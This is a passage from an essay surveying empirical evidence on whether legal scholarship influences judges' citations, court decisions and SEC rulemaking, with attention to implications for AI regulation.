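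These counts leave out a good deal of writing on AI. Schwartz and Petherbridge excluded books, and all the counts searched for journals, so they would miss think tank reports and working papers that no journal published. The fifteen abbreviations Burnworth lists would pick up the Berkeley Technology Law Journal but not the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, whose abbreviation contains neither "L. Rev." nor "L.J." This omission probably has little effect on the totals, but it matters to an author who publishes there.

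### Whose work the judges cite

Harvard's and Yale's journals were the most cited in every kind of court McClintock examined. In Burnworth's data, the Harvard Law Review and the Yale Law Journal each account for about 10 per cent of the Supreme Court's citations, the Columbia Law Review is third with 5 per cent, and other journals make up the remaining three quarters or so.

Lower courts cite a wider range of journals than the Supreme Court does. McClintock compared the journals courts cite most with a ranking based on citations by other law reviews. The Iowa Law Review ranked fortieth in the academic ranking but ninth among state supreme courts, and the Minnesota Law Review ranked twenty-fourth and seventh. State courts also cite far more articles than the Supreme Court does. In 1995–96 they made 244 of the 513 citations to the Harvard Law Review, and the Supreme Court made 15.

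Courts and scholars tend to cite different articles. McClintock describes a 1996 study in which Deborah Merritt and Melanie Putnam compared the thirty articles that courts cited most with the thirty that scholars cited most. Courts had cited only twelve of the scholars' thirty, and two of the courts' thirty had no citations in scholarly journals. Five of the courts' thirty dealt with the law of a single state and got all their citations from that state's courts. A professor who wants a judge to use an article on AI-generated evidence might therefore do better with a careful account of one state's rules than with a general theory.

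Studies that follow a set of articles over time make it easier to judge how likely courts are to ever cite an article. Schwartz and Petherbridge summarise two by Gregory Crespi. Courts had cited almost half of a set of articles on interpreting statutes, which Crespi considered a high rate, and 36.4 per cent of a set on contract law. Crespi also found that courts cite articles in the three most prestigious journals far more often than articles in lower-ranked ones. These were selected articles in fields that judges deal with every day, so the rate for law review articles in general is probably lower.

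A few authors account for many of the Supreme Court's citations to scholarship. Burnworth counted 921 cited authors. The justices cited 631 of them only once and fourteen more than ten times, including four at least twenty times. Burnworth codes twelve of the thirteen most-cited authors as affiliated with the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that has helped shape the current Court. The exception is Akhil Reed Amar of Yale.

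Burnworth searched the society's website for each professor and counted anyone who had spoken at two or more of its events as affiliated. Burnworth then made exceptions for Amar, Stephen Vladeck and Orin Kerr, as liberals whom the society often invites. Because the society likes to stage debates, it also invites opponents, and the rule can count them as affiliated. The exceptions cover only the opponents Burnworth recognised, and not everyone would put Kerr, a former clerk to Justice Kennedy, among the liberals. Without the exceptions, Amar would also count as affiliated and the result would be thirteen out of thirteen, so the rule does little to distinguish affiliated professors from others.

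Some of the invitations may have resulted from the citations, because the society invites well-known professors and citations by the Supreme Court make a professor well known. Burnworth also doesn't report how many similarly prominent law professors whom the Court has not cited would pass the test. If half of all leading constitutional scholars have spoken at two events, twelve out of thirteen is still striking, but less so than it first appears. The result probably does reflect a real tilt, because it agrees with Newton's finding about which justices increased their citations, but it doesn't cover the 631 authors whom the Court cited once.

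### Why an author's standing might matter

Better articles may simply end up in better journals. McClintock knew professors who accepted the offer from the highest-ranked journal that would take their article, and when most authors do this, the top journals get first pick. But McClintock noted in 1998 that student editors had few if any standards for judging articles. The journals at Stanford and Washington University now hide authors' names during much of the process, presumably because their editors think the names would sway them. Where editors can see a résumé, students who can't assess the argument can easily rely on the author's professorship at a famous school or an offer from a rival journal, though it is hard for outsiders to establish how much weight they give to either. A prestigious placement may therefore reflect the author's credentials as much as the quality of the work.

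Work from leading schools is also easier for judges to come across. Brett Kavanaugh said in 2023 that the binders his clerks prepare for each case must include law review articles. The clerks come mostly from a handful of law schools, know the professors there and may have edited the journals. If visibility matters, famous journals should lose some of their lead when searching gets easier, and there is some sign that they did. Harvard's and Yale's combined share of citations to McClintock's forty journals fell from 31 per cent in 1975–76 to 21 per cent in 1995–96, as lawyers took up electronic databases. Other changes in those years could have had the same effect.

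Some judges may look for authors who already agree with them. This best explains why Justice Thomas went from rarely citing law reviews to citing them in almost half of his opinions while the leading journals stayed the same. A general rise in the quality or visibility of scholarship would have affected liberal and conservative justices alike. But Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal who joined the Court in 2022, is among the justices who cite scholarship most often, so a new generation's habits may also play a part.

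A judge may also cite a famous name to lend weight to the opinion. Burnworth draws on work by the political scientist Robert Hume, who found that judges turn to sources without binding force when they expect resistance. The cases in which the Roberts Court cited the most scholarship fit this account, including *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, on carrying guns, and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which ended most race-conscious admissions. But these cases were also difficult, so the judges may have read more scholarship to learn about the issues.

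The four explanations have different consequences for an unknown author. If quality drives citations, a good article will eventually find readers. If visibility does, the author can post the draft early and send it to the lawyers in a pending case. Shared ideology and borrowed authority are harder to overcome, because the judge is choosing the author for reasons unrelated to the argument. Citation counts can't cleanly separate the four explanations, since the same professors tend to teach at leading schools, publish in leading journals and know the people who become clerks. Experiments could separate them, and the one with Wikipedia articles on Irish cases provides evidence on whether judges need a famous author.

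Scholars can also sign amicus briefs as a group. Legalytics' *the rise of scholars amicus briefs* describes 103 scholars' briefs that the Supreme Court cited between the 2015 and 2024 terms. More than 2,300 scholars signed them, an average of over twenty per brief. SCOTUSblog counts seven cited briefs from historians or related fields and seven from economists. Signing a brief takes much less effort than writing an article, and most signatories' names contribute little beyond adding to the total.

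### *Trump v. CASA* and *Loper Bright*

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy nationwide when an order protecting the people who sued would be enough. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, argued that courts had no long history of issuing such orders. She cited Samuel Bray, a law professor at the University of Chicago, eleven times, drawing on four of his articles.

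Bray has a stronger claim to influence than most cited authors. He set out the historical argument in the Harvard Law Review in 2017, and Thomas relied on it in a separate opinion a year later, so the article's path to the Court is documented. But the Justice Department had pressed for limits on nationwide orders under presidents of both parties, and the majority might have reached the same result by other reasoning. Prestige can't explain why the majority preferred Bray's history to Mila Sohoni's, which the same journal published in 2020. Ideology doesn't fully explain it either, because conservative groups had themselves used nationwide orders against Democratic presidents.

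The justices cited more scholarship in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, than in any other case in Burnworth's data. The dispute was over whether a federal agency could make fishing companies pay for the observers on their boats. The Court used the case to overrule *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the 1984 decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. If Congress has clearly given the agency a choice, the court checks that the agency stayed within its limits.

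*Loper Bright* matters to any federal agency that regulates AI, because most of these agencies rely on statutes that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, acts against misleading AI products under a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices that Congress enacted before modern computers existed. Under *Chevron*, an agency that stretched an old statute to cover a new technology could win by showing that its reading was reasonable. Now it has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. Articles that urge agencies to find new powers in old laws are therefore less promising than they were, and articles that help Congress write a clear grant of power are more useful. More judges may also read careful articles on what an existing statute means, because they can no longer leave the question to the agency. *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they review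 state agencies, and states differ on how far their judges should defer.

### Courts outside the United States

The American figures don't carry over to other legal systems. German courts routinely cite academic commentaries, which explain a statute section by section, and often note which view prevails among scholars. An author's standing may count for more there, since a view prevails partly because of who holds it. English judges long followed a convention against treating living authors as authorities, but it has faded. In *Spiliada Maritime Corporation v. Cansulex* (1986), a leading case on which country's courts should hear a dispute, Lord Goff thanked the academics whose writings had helped him. The Court of Justice of the European Union hardly ever cites scholarship in its judgments, but its Advocates General, who advise it on how to decide cases, often do in their opinions. Those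 opinions are therefore the place to start looking for scholars' influence on the Court's rulings, including its rulings on the EU's AI Act, which it has final authority to interpret.

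## What has been shown to change judges' decisions

Two studies come closer than citation counts to showing what changes judges' decisions, though neither tested legal scholarship. One measured the effect of free Wikipedia summaries on Irish courts, and the other measured the effect of an economics course that nearly half of American federal judges took.

### Wikipedia summaries of Irish cases

Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish court cases in 2019, which made Ireland a good place for an experiment. Thompson and colleagues could write about important decisions that had no article, whereas many famous American cases already have one. Irish courts also follow precedent much as American ones do.

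The researchers selected 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2017, in seven areas of law, and sorted them into 77 pairs. The cases in each pair came from the same area of law and the same year, and judges and the news media had mentioned them about equally often. Law students and faculty wrote a Wikipedia article on every case. The researchers randomly chose one article in each pair to publish and kept the other unpublished as a control. They published seven articles in April 2019, four in October 2019 and the remaining 66 in May 2020. They counted citations until the end of December 2020, so they followed most of the articles for only about seven months.

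The random choice matters because important cases attract both Wikipedia articles and citations. The researchers also had to allow for changes over time that affected every case, so they subtracted one change from another:

effect = (published cases after − published cases before) − (unpublished cases after − unpublished cases before)

Each term is the average number of citations per case per month. Publication added an estimated 0.12, or 23 per cent of the average of 0.52 in the year before. The estimate is shaky because a gap this large would appear by chance 7 to 12 per cent of the time, depending on the model, even if the articles had no effect. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent.

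The result is much firmer for the High Court, where the most serious Irish cases begin. Its judges cited the published cases 0.13 more times a month than they otherwise would have, a gap equal to 66 per cent of the baseline of 0.19. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. In the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court, the effect was almost zero. High Court citations of the unpublished cases fell over the same months, probably in part because of the pandemic, while citations of the published cases roughly held up. The published cases therefore got about twice as many High Court citations as they otherwise would have. A statistical model designed for counts gave the same answer.

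The articles also seem to have influenced the wording of judgments. The researchers wrote articles about both groups of cases but put only one group online. Judgments resembled the online articles more than the unpublished ones, even after the researchers removed the articles' quotations from the cases, which suggests that somebody used the summaries themselves and not just their links. This evidence is weaker than the citation counts because some versions of the test were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the similarity score has no natural scale, so nobody can say how much of a judgment came from Wikipedia.

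Judges, their assistants or the lawyers in the case could have read the Wikipedia articles. Thompson and colleagues suspect it was the judges or their assistants. They reason that if only the lawyers had used Wikipedia, both sides would have cited the cases with published articles, and judges would have both relied on those cases and rejected them as precedents more often. Citations supporting the judge's conclusion rose by 85 per cent, while citations distinguishing a case, which explain why it doesn't apply, barely changed. But judges had made about seven supporting citations for every distinguishing one, so even an equal percentage rise would have added very few distinguishing citations. The lawyers' written arguments might settle the question, but the researchers could not get them.

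The researchers did not measure which side won, so these findings do not show that anyone won a case because of Wikipedia. A judge who finds one precedent online may reach the same result as they would have with another. About five-sixths of the extra High Court citations were neutral, meaning that the judge mentioned the case while describing the law.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the difference between courts to workload. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the two appeal courts had one for every 26, so High Court judges had more reason to take a shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary workload. The difference could also arise because Supreme Court judges know their own court's decisions better than other judges do, and because lawyers have usually found the relevant precedents by the time a case reaches an appeal.

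The Wikipedia summaries were anonymous, so judges could not have relied on their authors' professional standing. The result therefore supports the view that judges cite what they can easily find. But the summaries covered Irish Supreme Court decisions, which High Court judges had to follow whether or not Wikipedia mentioned them. A new rule proposed by an unknown scholar has no such authority.

### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

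Henry Manne, a law professor, helped to found law and economics, a movement that evaluates legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. In 1976 he started the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which ran until 1998. Judges spent at least two weeks at a beachside hotel, with their families and at the organisers' expense. They studied subjects such as property rights, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics, and their teachers included the Nobel laureates Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended twice, described the teaching as intense.

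Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, with an emphasis on antitrust law, and all eleven paid. Ash and colleagues also quote a 1980 Washington Post report that the programme's 105 corporate contributors almost always had cases before a federal judge somewhere.

Nobody assigned judges to the course at random, so the researchers relied on the way it filled its places. The organisers invited every federal judge and admitted applicants in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s there were more applicants than places, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on how quickly he or she applied. Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, and measured the change against colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. In simplified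 form, their model is:

decision = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + γ × (1 if the judge has taken the course, 0 if not) + everything else

The researchers wanted to estimate how much judges changed, on average, after the course. Federal courts assign most cases to judges at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should be deciding similar cases. The data covered about 200,000 appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. The researchers measured language with software that scores how close an opinion's vocabulary is to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence".

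The table gives the main estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the reported standard error. The short run covers up to six years before and after the course for appeals judges, and slightly less for trial judges. Language is measured in standard deviations and the other rows in percentage points.

| Outcome | Short run | Short run, each decision counting equally | Whole career | Whole career, with judges who never attended as extra controls |
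|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language in opinions | 0.36 (0.10 to 0.61) | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.27) | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 (3 to 29) | −1 (−6 to 4) | 17 (8 to 27) | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases | 30 (5 to 56) | 23 (0 to 45) | 5 (−9 to 19) | −5 (−15 to 5) |
| Criminal sentences that include prison | 6 (1 to 12) | 7 (3 to 10) | 5 (1 to 9) | 4 (1 to 8) |

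Ash and colleagues emphasise the results in the short-run column. Judges who took the course wrote more like economists, voted more often against agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board and the Environmental Protection Agency, and sent more offenders to prison. Their sentences grew about 20 per cent longer, though the interval for that estimate just includes zero. The intervals are wide. The one for agency votes runs from 3 points, which would matter little, to 29 points, which would greatly change a judge's record.

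The other columns show how much the results depend on the researchers' choices. The effect on language fades over a judge's career and disappears when the comparison includes judges who never attended the course. Ash and colleagues object to including these judges because they started out using less economics language and may have been catching up through law schools and the Federalist Society, which were spreading the same ideas. The objection is fair, but if those judges did catch up without the course, that is a reason to doubt that it made a lasting difference to how judges wrote.

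The agency result is weak for a different reason, because its short-run effect depends on how votes are weighted. The researchers normally gave each year of a judge's work equal weight, whether the judge had one labour case that year or ten. When every vote counts equally, the short-run effect disappears. The researchers attribute this to a larger effect in the early years, when courts had fewer cases. But their estimate is 16.5 points for the years before 1987 and 15.7 for the whole period, so the early years explain little. Limiting the most extreme weights reduces the effect to 12 points, which is no longer clearly different from zero in the short run.

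Judges who attended the course were also already voting against the agencies more often in the three years before it, so some may have enrolled because their views were changing. That earlier shift disappears under several reasonable changes to the model, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, but Ash and colleagues concede that they cannot rule the explanation out. The average judge in their data also voted against the agencies 87 per cent of the time, which is surprising because agencies usually win most of their appeals. That average leaves room for an average rise of only 13 points, so either the 16-point estimate is too high or the researchers coded the votes in an odd way.

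The prison result is the most robust of the four, holding in every column of the table. It is also the hardest to connect with the teaching, because criminal law was a minor part of the course. Economists of the time argued that harsher punishment could make up for a low chance of being caught, and judges may have applied that idea on their own. A statistical test could not rule out that sentences were already rising before the course. The researchers also found a smaller effect for drug crimes, 5 points against 8 for other crimes, and linked it to Friedman's support for legalising drugs, but that difference is well within the range of chance.

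Ash and colleagues deal better with some other threats to their conclusions. Among judges who attended, the party of the president who appointed them did not predict the year they attended, although their age did. Attendance did not change how many economics cases a judge heard. The researchers also found little sign that judges passed the ideas on to colleagues, which would have blurred the comparison. They found no clear short-run effect in antitrust, the subject Manne had stressed to his donors, but they had only about a hundred cases.

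They also estimate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative rulings by appeals judges between the 1970s and the early 2000s. They get this by multiplying a 5-point effect by the 40 per cent of judges who attended, then dividing the resulting 2 points by the overall rise of 20. The 5-point effect is the whole-career estimate in the third row of the table. Its interval runs from −9 to 19, so the true share could be zero or several times larger than a tenth. The course probably changed some decisions, most likely criminal sentences, but its overall effect on American law is much less certain than its reputation suggests.

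### How far these results apply to articles

Reading the median law review article takes about an hour and a half. A judge on Manne's course may have spent close to a hundred hours in class, could question the lecturers over dinner, and then received mailings and invitations to further events. Ash and colleagues could not separate the lectures from everything that came with them, and some of the effect may have come from new friendships or from hiring different clerks. (They cite earlier work by Adam Bonica and colleagues, which found that a change in the ideology of a Supreme Court justice's clerks sometimes shifts the justice's votes.)

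The Irish Wikipedia articles were short, free and easy to find when someone needed a precedent, and they described law that already bound the judge. The course taught a general method that judges could apply to any case. An article on liability for AI systems is usually too long to serve as a quick reference, and reading one is too brief an experience to change how a judge thinks. Following it would also be a bigger step for a judge, because it typically proposes a rule that no court has adopted.

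The course did draw on legal scholarship, though. The judges read economics articles and a law-and-economics textbook, and many of the ideas came from academic work of the 1960s and 1970s. The study is therefore decent evidence that a body of scholarship can reach judges when an organisation pays to teach it, although it does not show the effect of any single article. Ash and colleagues also found that the judges' opinions did not come to resemble law journal articles.

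Nobody appears to have tested the effect of legal scholarship directly, by publishing a random half of a set of articles, or sending the articles to a random half of judges, and tracking the rulings. In MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, Thompson said the Irish study was, to the team's knowledge, the first randomised field experiment on how legal sources influence judges.

### Briefs written to persuade the Supreme Court

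Amicus briefs are closer to scholarship, because they argue for a legal result and professors often sign them. Larsen notes in *The Trouble With Amicus Facts* that amicus filings at the US Supreme Court rose by 800 per cent over fifty years. The evidence on whether these briefs change decisions is weaker than the evidence from the two studies above, because no one assigns briefs to cases at random.

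Collins, Corley and Hamner (2015), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, compared 2,016 amicus briefs with the 229 majority opinions in the same cases, all from the 2002 to 2004 terms. They used plagiarism-detection software to find shared strings of at least six words, allowing for small edits. On average, 2.7 per cent of an opinion's wording, or about 300 words, matched a given amicus brief, though one brief in five had no matches. Earlier research with the same method found 9.8 per cent for the parties' briefs and 4.3 per cent for the lower courts' opinions.

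Opinions matched briefs from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, more than twice as much as other briefs. In *Clackamas Gastroenterology v. Wells* (2003), for instance, the Court decided whether doctors who own their practice count as its employees, and the majority repeated the government's proposed test almost word for word. State governments had a small advantage over ordinary filers, and so did nine private groups that Supreme Court clerks had named as worth a closer look, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Chamber of Commerce. The names came from a survey in *Best Friends?* (Lynch 2004), in which one clerk put the Solicitor General's briefs "head and shoulders" above the rest. The list includes only organisations, so a brief from a group of law professors would count among those from ordinary filers.

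Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know what an opinion would have said without the amicus briefs. A justice's wording may match an outside lawyer's because both quoted the same statute or borrowed from a party's brief. This complicates one of the study's more surprising findings, that justices use more language from an amicus brief when it repeats the arguments of the side it supports. The Court's rules discourage such repetition, and the researchers suggest that hearing an argument twice makes it more convincing. But if a justice copies a passage from the party's brief, the opinion will also match any amicus brief that copied it. Collins and colleagues adjust for the opinion's overall borrowing from other sources, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

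They also found that opinions share less wording with amicus briefs when the justices spoke more at oral argument, a sign that a case is important or complicated. The justices may therefore borrow wording mostly for convenience in routine cases.

Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) found that when the two sides have about the same number of briefs, the standing of the groups behind them helps to predict who wins. They open with *Knox v. Service Employees International Union*, a 2012 case about charging workers who had not joined a union for its political campaign. Two briefs supported the union. The only brief for the workers, from the Pacific Legal Foundation and two other conservative or libertarian groups, urged the Court to overturn its own precedent. The Court ruled for the workers and held for the first time that letting them opt out of such a charge was not enough. The foundation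 had anticipated this result, which legal scholarship on the pending case had not mentioned, though the majority may well have wanted it anyway.

Scholars may influence judges more with facts than with legal argument. Larsen thinks the most influential briefs may be those that add new facts to the record. A court deciding a case about AI will need someone to explain how the system works. But the parties have not tested those facts at trial, and each side can find experts. The opinions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, cited six scholars' briefs, according to Legalytics. The majority discussed a brief from historians' associations but rejected its account of why states had banned abortion.

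Scholars can also write for an organisation that clerks already trust. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court adopted the test it still uses for laws that treat men and women differently, which requires the government to show that the distinction substantially serves an important purpose. Collins and colleagues cite research that credits a large part in that choice to an ACLU brief that Ginsburg, then a law professor at Columbia, helped to write.

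## Whether academic comments change agency rules

Agencies must answer significant comments on a proposed rule, but they don't have to act on them. The best evidence on whether academics' comments change rules comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates stock exchanges, listed companies and investment firms. The SEC posts the comments it receives along with notes of its officials' meetings with outsiders, and researchers have recently used large language models to sort tens of thousands of these documents. They found that the SEC regularly cites academics, but they found little sign that academics' comments change its rules, and companies seem to have more influence.

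### Citing research after losing in court

In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that would have let shareholders list their own board candidates on the ballot a company sends to investors. Two business groups sued. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule because the SEC had not properly analysed its costs and benefits.

Geoffroy and Lee (2021), in *The Role of Academic Research in SEC Rulemaking*, used this defeat to study when an agency turns to research. They hand-collected the 879 academic papers that the SEC cited in 176 proposed and 181 final rules from 2007 to 2017. After the ruling, the SEC cited more papers in its proposals, especially papers on the costs of regulation.

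This suggests that the SEC cites research partly to survive lawsuits. After the court criticised its treatment of costs, the agency cited more work on costs. If its staff had been reading research only to learn from it, they would have had little reason to change what they cited after the ruling. The rules of judicial review also encourage agencies to cite research. *Following the rules*, a 2023 guide from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, explains that a court reviewing a rule considers only evidence that the agency disclosed in its proposal or that somebody submitted in a comment. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to cite the relevant studies early.

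Research cited for this reason can still affect a rule, because staff who must write about costs may notice a cost they had missed. Geoffroy and Lee also asked academics whose papers the SEC had cited how well it had described their work. Two thirds called the description completely or mostly accurate, and 11 per cent called it mostly or completely inaccurate. About half found it substantive, and a quarter did not. These answers are evidence against the idea that the SEC cites papers purely as decoration, although academics whose work it had not cited rated its accuracy lower. SEC staff did not seem to have contacted the academics they cited.

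The study compares one agency before and after one event, and other things changed around then. Congress had just passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the SEC to write dozens of new rules. Academics may also have written more papers on securities regulation because the SEC wanted them, as Geoffroy and Lee acknowledge. The increase in citations was associated with fewer negative comments across 18,806 letters on 105 proposals, but the SEC may have stopped proposing controversial rules. More citations may not have fixed the original problem either. *The Long Road Back* (2012) argues that the shareholder ballot rule was badly flawed, but probably not because of inadequate cost-benefit analysis.

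### What letters and meetings predict

Geoffroy and Lee studied academic papers, while *SEC Rulemaking* (Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues, 2025) studies comment letters, including those from academics. It uses language models to analyse 84,826 comments and 5,700 meeting memoranda from 512 SEC proceedings between 1995 and 2025, and tests whether they correlate with whether the SEC adopted the rule, whether anyone challenged it in court, and whether it survived. Comments by academics were not statistically significantly correlated with any of these outcomes. Rules with more meeting memoranda were less likely to be adopted and more likely to face a lawsuit.

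The statistically insignificant result for academics doesn't show that their comments have no effect. The three outcomes concern the fate of a whole rule, so they would not capture a professor persuading the SEC to rewrite one definition. In a follow-up, *Judicial Review of SEC Rulemaking*, Pritchard (2026) reported that opponents had challenged only 27 of 336 adopted rules in court and that the SEC had lost at least once on 15 of them. With so few cases, researchers could easily miss a fairly large effect on whether a rule survives.

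The meetings are also weaker evidence of influence than they first appear, because a controversial rule will attract both meetings and lawsuits. But the follow-up makes it more plausible that meetings matter. Among the measures of participation, the number of meetings was the most consistent predictor of a lawsuit, while the total number of comments did not predict one once the researchers controlled for other features of the record. For a given total number of meetings, more meetings with industry groups were associated with fewer lawsuits. Pritchard suggests that the SEC may have settled some objections in private.

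The SEC also tended to lose when challengers argued that it had ignored comments, so the duty to answer them has real force. But someone has to sue, and most who do are industry groups and other well-funded organisations. A professor's objection is therefore most useful when a company with the means to sue shares it. *Suing the SEC* (2026) traces the rise in lawsuits against the agency to the 2010s, under both Republican and Democratic administrations, although the number has fallen under the current chair.

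*Who Gets a Seat at the Table?* (Guseva, Hutton and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, had similar findings. It examined 453 proposed rules and found that the SEC was more likely to incorporate input from sophisticated participants. The number of letters mattered less than who sent them. Individual investors sent most of the letters, while institutions sent detailed ones and met officials.

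### Whose views end up in the rule

*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, 2026) examines the content of SEC rules. When the SEC proposes a rule, it asks the public specific questions about it. The paper uses a language model to match the answers in more than 65,000 letters to the questions in 417 proposals from 1995 to 2024, yielding about 395,000 separate positions. It then checks whether each position agreed with the proposal and with the SEC's final decision to adopt or drop the provision.

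Firms agreed with the proposed text 64 per cent of the time, and individual investors 39 per cent. Proposals were about 7.2 percentage points more likely to match the views of firms that met SEC officials. Among people answering the same question, firms were 7.9 points more likely than the average writer to agree with a proposal, but only about 1.2 points more likely to agree with the provisions the SEC adopted.

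Comment letters arrive after the SEC publishes a proposal, so they can't have shaped it. Any agreement between the letters and the proposal must come from earlier contact, or from the SEC and the firms already sharing the same views. The figure for meetings has a similar problem, because officials also meet firms after publishing a proposal. Firms that get meetings may also be large ones whose views the SEC would have considered anyway. Downing and colleagues say that they measured agreement, not the effect of letters, and that an agency may side with one group for good reasons.

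Downing and colleagues grouped academics with auditors and lawyers as "experts". The SEC cited experts' letters far more often than their apparent influence on the final rule would predict. Downing and colleagues think the SEC uses these letters to explain its decisions even when it hasn't accepted their specific positions, much as a judge may cite an article to support a conclusion already reached. The SEC was more likely to adopt a provision experts favored when they agreed with one another. But auditors and lawyers often have clients with a stake in the rule, so these results may not reflect the influence of professors.

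*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted academics separately. It examined 25 SEC rules, completed between 2007 and 2023, on corporate governance (how companies are run and supervised). After more than 400,000 form letters were removed, 6,621 letters remained, of which academics wrote 188 and public companies 327. The SEC cited 61 per cent of the companies' letters and 34 per cent of the academics'. The academics' letters were on average more than twice as long as the companies', and GPT-4 rated them almost as sophisticated.

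Their main measure of influence counts only letters that the SEC cited when it explained a material change to its proposal:

net aligned changes = changes in the direction the letter wanted − changes in the opposite direction

For example, the SEC proposed making directors and officers wait 120 days before trading their company's shares under a new trading plan. The final rule allows a wait as short as 90 days. FedEx had called 120 days too long, so its letter gains a point, while the letter from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, loses one because it had supported a long wait. On average, companies scored 0.24 and academics −0.10.

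The negative score seems to mean that professors did worse than if they had stayed silent, but it can be explained almost entirely by the side they took. Of the 49 material changes, 28 favoured managers and 13 favoured shareholders. Nearly all the companies' letters favoured managers, while 70 per cent of the academics' letters favoured shareholders and 29 per cent favoured managers. If the SEC had cited every letter equally often, whoever wrote it, each group's score would depend only on its share of letters favouring managers minus its share favouring shareholders. That difference was 0.93 for companies and −0.41 for academics, so the companies' score of 0.24 implies this score for academics:

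0.24 × (−0.41 / 0.93) ≈ −0.11

This calculation is rough because it assumes that both groups spread their letters across the rules in the same way. But its result is so close to the actual −0.10 that the score can't show that the SEC gave professors' arguments less weight than companies' arguments. The score also doesn't count it as a success when a letter persuaded the SEC to keep a provision. Companies may still be the reason most changes favoured managers, and the gap in citation rates is harder to dismiss because the SEC cites letters on both sides.

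Du and colleagues also consider whether comments might not matter because the SEC proposes strict rules that it already plans to soften. They argue that investors would then have expected the changes. But when the SEC cited a company's letter in making a change that favoured managers, the company's shares fell by about 0.7 per cent relative to the market around the release of the final rule. The fall suggests that the changes surprised investors, but it doesn't show that the letters caused the changes. Du and colleagues don't claim that they did, because companies also lobby in private.

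They suspect that the SEC listens to companies partly because companies can sue. A letter's sophistication no longer predicted its influence once they accounted for who sent it. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026), a study of letters from members of Congress, however, found that the SEC responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others.

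### Influence that a count of letters would miss

Academics may have little measurable effect because so few submit comments. They sent fewer than 3 per cent of the letters that Du and colleagues studied, which is seven or eight letters per rule. SIEPR surveyed Stanford and Yale faculty affiliated with two policy institutes, and 45 per cent of those who replied had little or no familiarity with federal rulemaking. Only 38 of 208 replied, and they were probably more interested in policy than those who didn't. Universities give little credit for comments, and the comment period is often too short for a busy researcher. IILF, which encourages law and finance professors to write to the SEC, also says they often lack the resources or incentives to do so.

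One of SIEPR's examples shows how a good comment letter might change a rule. The federal agency that runs the health insurance marketplaces had proposed a new method for adjusting payments between insurers. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution and Timothy Layton of Harvard warned that the method could drive insurers out of some markets. The agency acknowledged commenters' concerns about competition and dropped the method, but it didn't cite the research they had submitted, so a count of citations would miss this case. The example is promising, but it doesn't prove that the letter changed the agency's decision, because others may have raised the same objection.

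Some academics may influence a proposal before the comment period opens. *Democratizing Rule Development* (2021) describes the early stages of rulemaking as crucial, which fits the finding that firms' advantage is largest at the proposal stage. In September 2025 a group of law professors called the Shadow SEC opposed President Trump's suggestion that companies report results every six months instead of every quarter, but said that if the SEC insisted on a change, the second-best solution would be to let each company choose. In May 2026 the SEC proposed giving companies that choice, as Shadow SEC (2026) noted in its comment. The professors may have contributed to this, but an optional scheme is an obvious compromise, and the president had already asked for six-month reporting.

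The same proposal offers a better test of academic influence. By 8 August 2026, 99.5 per cent of more than 170,000 letters opposed it, according to an Ohio State University tracker reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. With so many opponents, nobody will be able to credit a particular professor if the SEC abandons the plan. But *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), by academics who study company reports, also made a narrower request that companies choosing six-monthly reports give their second-half results separately in the annual report, as Pett explains in *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News. So Why Keep It?* If that requirement appears in the final rule, and no major investor or accounting firm asked for it, the academics will have a good claim to have influenced the rule.

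Academics can also join the agency. In SIEPR's survey, many of the faculty who had taken part in rulemaking had worked in the executive branch. Joseph Grundfest, who co-wrote the study that found no effect from academics' comments, was an SEC commissioner in the 1980s. Gary Gensler taught at MIT and wrote about AI in finance before becoming the SEC's chair in 2021. Two years later the SEC proposed to stop brokers and investment advisers from using predictive software, including AI, in ways that put their own interests ahead of their customers'. The SEC's *Comments on Conflicts of Interest* lists a letter from two finance professors, including the agency's former chief economist, S.P. Kothari, and memoranda of officials' meetings with a law firm. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after Gensler had left. An academic in office can get an idea as far as a proposal, but that shows the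 influence of the office more than that of the scholarship.

### How far the SEC is typical

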